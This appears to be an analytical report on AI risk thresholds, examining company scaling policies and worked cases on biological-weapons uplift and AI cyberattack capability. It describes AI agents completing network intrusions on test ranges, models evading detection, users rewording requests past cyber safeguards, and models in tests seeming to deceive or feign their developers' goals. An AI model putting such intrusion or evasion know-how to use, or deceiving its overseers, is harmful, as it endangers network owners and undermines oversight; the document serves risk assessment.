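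As changed in July 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires progress to be twice as fast as expected, plausibly because of automation, and also twice the fastest rate sustained without much AI help. Suppose progress would have slowed to a third of its usual pace without AI, but AI kept it steady. AI would have tripled the pace, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. That is a sensible target, but it means AI could contribute a great deal to progress without meeting the threshold.

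On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The company believed, but was not certain, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Anthropic was acting on a forecast, which gives more lead time than waiting for a test result but is harder for outsiders to check.

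Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying highly capable models only when it has a clear lead over its rivals or when all the relevant rivals have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. It can still choose to pause at other times. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety measures could keep up.

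OpenAI also had to work out part of its response late. When it revised its framework in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, after a security incident and early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cyberattack, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also promises a revised framework. The threshold led OpenAI to delay training, but the company was still designing some of the protections after it had seen the evidence.

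### Retroactive commitments

Some advocates of AI safety argue that companies should also follow the if-then commitments a careful person would have written in 2020, even if the companies never made them. They suggest that one would have been to pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things in tests, or come close, and development has continued. These advocates therefore think companies should pause now, until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place. They think it matters little whether a model clearly met each condition, because the rule should apply to systems that look potentially dangerous.

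People do get used to each new capability and judge the next one against it, and the argument guards against this. But anyone who writes a 2020 commitment today knows what happened since, and will tend to include the warnings that came true. A careful person in 2020 might also have demanded a pause when a machine passed the Turing test. Commitments that companies published at the time are better evidence, and the table shows that companies loosened several of them.

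Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each revision on its merits, because early commitments can turn out to be mistaken. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons advice was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. A company that paused alone in the grey zone might persuade nobody and seem to be raising a false alarm.

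Karnofsky also reports that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause extremely damaging to the company, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Removing the automatic pause reduces that pressure, but so would letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge such safety arguments.

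New evidence justifies some of the revisions better than others. Anthropic moved its threshold for self-copying after changing its mind about the danger. It concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for stronger protections. The February 2026 change had a different basis. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years without something like a pause, and he thought that pausing alone would do little good. Under the cost rule, the cost was high and the share averted was low, but the probability of harm had not fallen.

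GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company could make that harder by stating in advance what evidence would justify loosening each threshold, such as a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices with only the internet.

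## Worked case: biological weapons

In one such trial, in the summer of 2025, novices with AI models completed a set of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). But a few months earlier, an AI model had reached a milestone that experts associated with a fivefold rise in the risk of a deadly epidemic. Which result deserves more weight depends on what has kept people from making biological weapons.

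### A written test as the milestone

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 capabilities AI might gain. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, their median forecast rose to 1.5%.

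Most of the people surveyed did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second milestone on the list, a strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, describes the test on which o3 scored 43.8% and individual virologists averaged 22.1%. Virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio dropped the questions that nonexperts could answer with a web search, which left 322. About two-thirds of those include an image.

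The scores understate what both the virologists and the model know. To get a question right, a test-taker must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If a list has six statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would get about 23% of the questions right, and someone who judges 87% correctly would get about 43%. A two-to-one lead could therefore come from a fairly modest advantage on each statement. The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio thinks models do well partly because their training data contains so much of what experts agree on, while any single expert has gaps.

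*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what a safety test measured and which claims the results support. The virology test measured whether a model could tell a specialist what had probably gone wrong with an experiment. When the scores came out, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". For that to happen, an amateur would also have to get far enough in an experiment to run into a specialist's problem, describe it properly and carry out the advice. SecureBio agreed that asking such questions takes some expertise, but replied that manuals, tutorials and the same AI models can help people get that far.

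The experts may have read too much into the test. Their median forecast was slightly lower, at 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all nonexperts to make influenza virus, which is much closer to the harm than a test score is. The difference may be noise, since a median from 46 people is imprecise. But a written score matters mainly as evidence of laboratory ability, so it should move the forecast considerably less than the ability itself.

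The experts were more optimistic about reducing the risk. They estimated that it would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and made the safeguards hard to get around, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

The public also learned of the milestone late. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, but SecureBio didn't publish the test until about 14 months later. Until then, the public was using such models without knowing how they compared with virologists.

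### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with other resources. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had their safety filters turned off.

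The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

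Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
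| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It also finished growing cells about six days sooner. None of the differences in success rates was statistically significant among all 153 participants, though the one for growing cells came close. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

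The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but so many people failed that its main comparison is only weak evidence against a doubling of the odds of success. The organizers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they actually saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

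The low completion rate is also only limited reassurance. If success on the three core tasks were independent, about 2% of participants with AI and 1.2% without it would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher because people who could do one task could often do the others, and because participants had to grow cells before attempting the virus. A potential attacker could resemble the five beginners who did all the core work in at most 156 hours, with only the internet for help, rather than the average participant.

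However, they had a lot of help from the setting. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into a single project. A harmless virus is also generally easier to make than influenza, and is far from a weapon. The trial covered one part of the path to harm, leaving out the earlier step of getting the equipment and all the later steps.

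### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
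| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 were biosecurity experts, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so the ranking is only suggestive.

A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people succeeding in the AI group, but only four did. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks would be for beginners. It is less clear that they overestimated how much AI multiplies success. Their medians imply a factor of about 2.25, which is just inside Active Site's range for the core tasks, 0.69 to 2.4. The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but the ratio between their two forecasts was 1.33, almost the same as the trial team's best estimate of 1.32. This may be a coincidence, or the virologists may have known how little written advice helps in the lab but forgotten what it is like to be a beginner.

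The same 77 people estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%. The median is surprisingly low, given that the Forecasting Research Institute ran this survey after o3 had reached the virology milestone, which the earlier experts had said would put the risk at 1.5%. The new question was also slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The 77 were mostly different kinds of forecaster from the earlier experts, and some may not have heard about o3's result. Still, if the milestone had been a convincing alarm, we would expect people who answered after it to give a higher figure.

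Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. The forecasters revised their views of novices' laboratory ability more readily than their estimates of the outbreak risk, which is reasonable if novices account for only part of that risk.

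### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result in a study that involved no laboratory work. They gave novices difficult biology problems, including questions from the virology test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores for comparison.

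Even with AI, the novices got most answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives their overall accuracy as 5% without AI and 17% with it. (Those figures imply a factor of about 3.4, so the published 4.16 probably includes a statistical adjustment.) The study was also small, with 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing language models.

The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices failed to obtain or use some good advice. Results from the laboratory trial may partly explain this. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although much of the work involves judging things by sight. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners learn more from watching a technique than from reading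 about it. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The two studies seem to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written guidance can't replace hands-on experience. AI helped a lot with answering questions but only a little with laboratory work. But the laboratory work also involved planning, and a bad plan would make a novice fail even if they carried it out skillfully.

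Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, accept that expert judgment is a barrier but think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. They point out that US colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

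The trial supports them on one point, because more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells. The organizers had expected this to be hard for beginners, since it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The other two core tasks were much harder, and the success rates can't show whether participants failed because of poor technique or poor planning.

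Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two for the DNA task. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine and how to join them. A computer can do this part entirely, so a good AI adviser should help most here.

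The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method.

| Stage of the DNA task | People with AI | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
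| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Reached the bench with a workable plan | 29 | 48% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Counting only people with a workable plan raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). But 41% is an upper estimate, because the 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and some of the 31 with unworkable plans would have made mistakes at the bench anyway. If all 31 had still failed with workable plans, the rate for all 60 would have been 20%. So with perfect planning advice, between 12 and 25 of the 60 would probably have succeeded.

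On these figures, neither obstacle was clearly the main one. Success requires passing every stage, so giving all 60 people a workable plan would have multiplied the number of successes by at most 2.1, and making the bench work certain to succeed would have multiplied it by 2.4. Bad advice is a better explanation for why AI didn't help than for why novices failed, because the internet group had no AI advice and did about as well as the AI group, and 17 people failed even with a workable plan.

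The planning obstacle has probably shrunk since then. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If current models fixed the planning stage completely and changed nothing else, the completion rate for the core tasks might double, from about 5% to about 10%. The forecasters, who had not seen this analysis, expected 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 one. A repeat with current models could therefore surprise them again, this time by exceeding their forecast.

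Better planning would leave hands-on skill and judgment as the main obstacles. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company's test of whether AI agents can decide which experiment to run next, provides some recent evidence on judgment. Its 20 tasks come from real laboratory records, and graders compare each answer with what the laboratory decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give. The scores probably understate the agents' judgment somewhat, because the laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one.

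Automation might also make hands-on skill less important. OpenAI reported in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had made a routine laboratory method 79 times as efficient. In a later project, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, the model designed experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Professionals ran both projects, so the results show little about what a novice could do. But where machines do the physical work, testing novices' manual skill would measure the wrong obstacle. Someone watching for danger should also track how much such laboratories can do without skilled staff and how carefully their owners control access.

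### From test results to risk

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, has worked on converting results like these into estimates of risk. The basic approach is to estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic, how likely each is to succeed and how much harm a success would do, then estimate how much AI changes each figure. A laboratory trial helps estimate the chance of success, but it can't show how many people would try.

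A simple version makes use of the forecasts above. Suppose a share f of today's risk comes from novices, and AI multiplies their chance of success by m. If nothing else changes, then

new risk = old risk × [1 + f × (m − 1)].

Suppose the old risk is 0.3%. Novices account for a third of it, and accidents and people who already have the skills account for the rest.

| AI multiplies novices' success by | New annual risk |
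|---|---|
| 1.42 (the trial's estimate for a typical task) | 0.34% |
| 2.62 (the top of its range) | 0.46% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% |

The one-third share is a guess, but the forecasters answered roughly as if a third of the risk depended on novices' success in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Their median forecast of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. For a repeat in which 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%.

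By the same formula, AI would have to multiply novices' success rate by 13 to bring the risk to the 1.5% that the earlier experts associated with the virology test. From a starting rate of 5%, about 65% of novices would have to complete the core tasks. The mid-2025 trial fell far short of this, which is a good reason to think the experts chose a milestone too far removed from the obstacle, or gave it too much weight.

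The formula could also understate the danger, because more people might try if they thought success was likely, and AI might help with the steps after the laboratory work. But if novices account for only a tenth of the risk, a fivefold increase in their success would bring the total to just 0.42%. In that case it would be more important to know how much AI helps people who already have some training.

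### People who already have training

The evidence on trained people comes mostly from AI companies, and mostly from written plans. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to work out parts of a biological threat on paper, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

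Later models helped more. According to Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet on a task about reconstructing a virus. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on their plans, compared with 0.37 for those without. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. A single remaining error can make even a much-improved plan fail, so a score 1.7 times as high doesn't mean that success is 1.7 times as likely.

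In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the threshold for replacing rare experts. The trial does not contradict the first judgment, because its participants had less training than the people Anthropic describes and used models more than a year older.

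AI companies already have to deal with users who have scientific training. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This doesn't show how much the models helped the scientists, or that the scientists intended harm. But people with such training have already overcome the obstacle that the novice trial measured.

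### The result to look for next

Another written test would add little, since AI models already outscore experts on several. Repeating the novice trial with current models would be more useful. With the original number of participants, it would have about a 97% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, the result that would roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the risk. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would require around 300 people in each group, four times as many as in the original trial.

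But the forecasters thought a result as high as 25% was very unlikely in the next few years, and testing for a signal that seldom occurs is unlikely to teach us much. There is more to learn about people with some laboratory training, because there seems to be no published laboratory trial that measures how much AI helps them. Bad advice from the AI is also least likely to hide the effect in this group, since they can spot some of the errors.

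The most informative next result would come from a laboratory trial in which people with basic training work on harmless tasks from the first plan to the finished product. One group should have only the internet, another the best current AI models, and a third should also be able to consult a human expert by chat. The third group would show how much good written advice can help. If people with an expert's advice did much better than people with AI, the quality of advice would still be the main limit, and each improvement in the models would bring the danger closer. If the AI group did as well as the expert's group and both did far better than the internet group, AI would already have removed that limit for people with basic training. If neither kind of advice helped much, people would be held back by something a chat can't supply, and higher AI scores on written tests would be a poor reason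 for alarm.

A null result would be less reassuring about later models than about the ones tested, so someone would have to repeat the trial about once a year. The organizers could agree beforehand with governments and AI companies on how to respond to each outcome. Screening DNA orders and protecting models against misuse impose little enough burden that they needn't wait for the trial. Its result would be more useful for deciding whether to take more disruptive steps, such as restricting which scientists may use the most capable models without supervision.

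## Worked case: cyberattack

Unlike making a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network is done entirely on computers, so testers can watch an AI agent do all of it. AI systems first beat a weakly defended test network in April 2026 and a hardened one about seven months later, whereas the lags between milestones in other technologies were often decades long.

### Puzzles, single flaws and whole networks

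The simplest tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which testers hide a piece of text in a flawed system for the model to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved such puzzles 73% of the time. Unlike a real intruder, however, someone solving a puzzle knows that it has a solution.

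Other tests measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one of these, ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The recent flaws may have been harder, or the model may have read about the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score was weak evidence of how the model would do on flaws that were new to it.

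The most demanding tests use a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole intrusion. Each kind of test checks for a different obstacle:

| Test | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Skill at one problem that has a solution | Choosing where to look and joining many steps |
| Flaws in software | Turning a weakness into a working attack | Whether the weakness leads anywhere in a particular network |
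| Weakly defended network | Carrying a plan through dozens of steps | Getting in at the start, strong security, people who respond |
| Hardened network | Finding a route that the designers tried to close | People who respond, stealth, the variety of real networks |

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. Both are small and have no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. The third range in the table, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has much stronger security.

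| Range | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. It had got stuck in the office part of the network and so never faced the obstacle the range was built to test.

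AISI published its results on the Zero Energy cyber range on December 1, 2026. Its earlier ranges contained a planted way in, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says this one did not. A security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models received only a goal and administrative control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A higher token limit doesn't explain the improvement, because the newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and AISI had already allowed 100 million on The Last Ones in April.

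Several conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse such requests. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network also lacked the cloud services, real users and old systems that are common in real companies. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

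The setup error matters less if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model could get past the outward-facing machines in 30% of attempts. Seven independent attempts would give it a 92% chance of at least one success, for less than $1,200. But if a security team notices the first failure and shuts the intruder out, the attacker may not get a second attempt. The lack of a security team in the test is therefore a bigger gap in the evidence than the setup error.

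Even under these conditions, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, though a rate that high would deter few attackers.

### What the trend implied before April

AISI's estimates show what a well-informed observer could have expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months.

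For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the task length was 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take log₂(480/16), or 4.9, doublings. That would have taken until about September 2027 at the February rate, or early 2029 at the November rate. Mythos Preview reached eight hours in the spring of 2026, when it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

This comparison probably overstates the surprise. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend for the best models, six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI had timed human experts on only some of them. AISI also warned that its curve was not a prediction. But the gap is more than a year even at the faster rate, so it is hard to attribute all of it to measurement.

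### How people read the first success

Many people treated Mythos Preview as a warning. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic thought the model was dangerous enough to justify an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. A report with contributions from former heads of US cyber agencies said that abilities once limited to states were "becoming broadly accessible", according to CyberScoop. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on cyber operations that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

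Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its release. The similar test results show that Mythos Preview wasn't unique, which makes the danger harder to contain. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because attackers would probably need more than a few weeks to put a new model to use.

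AISI was more careful. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also said tests without defenses would soon be too easy, and promised harder ranges.

Even so, the next success surprised AISI. Its chief executive had expected Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

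The April results gave some reason to expect a short lag. If The Last Ones consisted of 32 independent and equally hard steps, winning 30% of the time would require 96.3% reliability on each step, and winning 60% of the time would require 98.4%. A model that wins three times in ten would then need only a small gain in reliability per step to win most of the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview did win twice as often, although ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that it was better.

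Even on the February trend, models would be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long by November, equivalent to about 56 hours of an expert's time. The trend also implied that the length of these tasks would double while AISI was building the next range. Testers who need five months to build a test should design it for the models they expect five months later.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, but the two models were closer on tests of the separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra scored 100% on both. Small gains on each step could have produced much of the jump on Zero Energy. But AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier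 ranges. Sol may have failed because it lacked the ability to do original research.

### Attacks and defenses outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies were using AI in attacks before any AI system could complete an intrusion alone. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign, while people made the main decisions. Both reports came months before any model finished The Last Ones, so a fully autonomous success would have come too late to signal that AI had become useful to attackers.

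*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, so many real networks lack the obstacles that Zero Energy was designed to test.

Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a wider rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One attack tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was easy to detect. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

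Attackers caused this harm by attacking more targets, faster and more cheaply. Skilled labor had been the main limit on doing so. The Last Ones was a better signal of this harm than Zero Energy because it showed that a model could do that labor against a poorly defended network. Zero Energy is more relevant to well-protected targets, such as banks and power companies.

Defenders have used AI too. In August 2025, at the final of a DARPA contest, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and 18 real ones. By the autumn of 2026, big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). At the start of November,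 officials had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. That is compatible with the rise in AI-assisted attacks, since attackers can use AI on old weaknesses without increasing total exploitation much.

The number of fixes overstates the gain in security, because a fix protects only the organizations that install it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough. An attacker loses little when its agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent can harm the organization it is meant to protect, for example by wrongly shutting down a hospital's network.

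Access to the strongest abilities is also spreading. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to whole intrusions, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about March 2027. The lag may well be longer for long tasks. However long it is, nobody can reliably keep safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers.

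### The basis for the "Critical" rating

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched that model in November.

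Zero Energy is fairly good evidence for the second route. The network was hardened, the models were given only a goal, and they devised new techniques. AISI said the results supported the rating for both Astra models. The main doubt is whether a network counts as hardened when nobody is watching it. The goal was also narrow.

The public evidence for the first route is weaker. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The 39.0% score on recent flaws is also far from mastery, although an attacker may need to exploit only one flaw.

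The rating seems justified, since either route is enough. It is more a judgement about what OpenAI can no longer rule out than proof of what the model would do to a real bank, because getting that proof would mean waiting for an attack.

The rating doesn't account for safeguards, so the risk from the public version depends on how well they hold. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate alone can't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. A persistent user could try many wordings, but an intrusion also takes many requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts for suspicious patterns.

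### Stealth as the next obstacle

Stealth is the most likely remaining constraint on attacks against well-defended networks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, while the other scores rose to 100%. The noisy attacks that the NCSC has seen are consistent with this, though quiet ones are less likely to be in its records.

Suppose an intrusion passes five points where a watchful team could catch it, and the model gets past each one independently 52% of the time. The whole intrusion would go unnoticed in about 4% of attempts. If the model got past each point 90% of the time, that figure would be 59%. A rise in the evasion score would therefore be an earlier warning than the model beating another cyber range.

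A useful milestone would be a model reaching its goal in a network like Zero Energy, with the setup error fixed, a trained team responding and the number of attempts limited. The testers should record how far each model gets before the team stops it, because a pass-or-fail result would show no progress until a model reached the goal. They should also test a skilled person working with the model, because skilled attackers were using models well before any model could work alone.

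Installing updates and controlling access are already worthwhile against current attacks, but infrastructure is harder to protect quickly. In November the NCSC said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). An operator that needs three years to replace vulnerable equipment can't count on finishing in time and would need a stopgap, such as disconnecting it from outside networks.

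## Worked case: AI systems that do AI research

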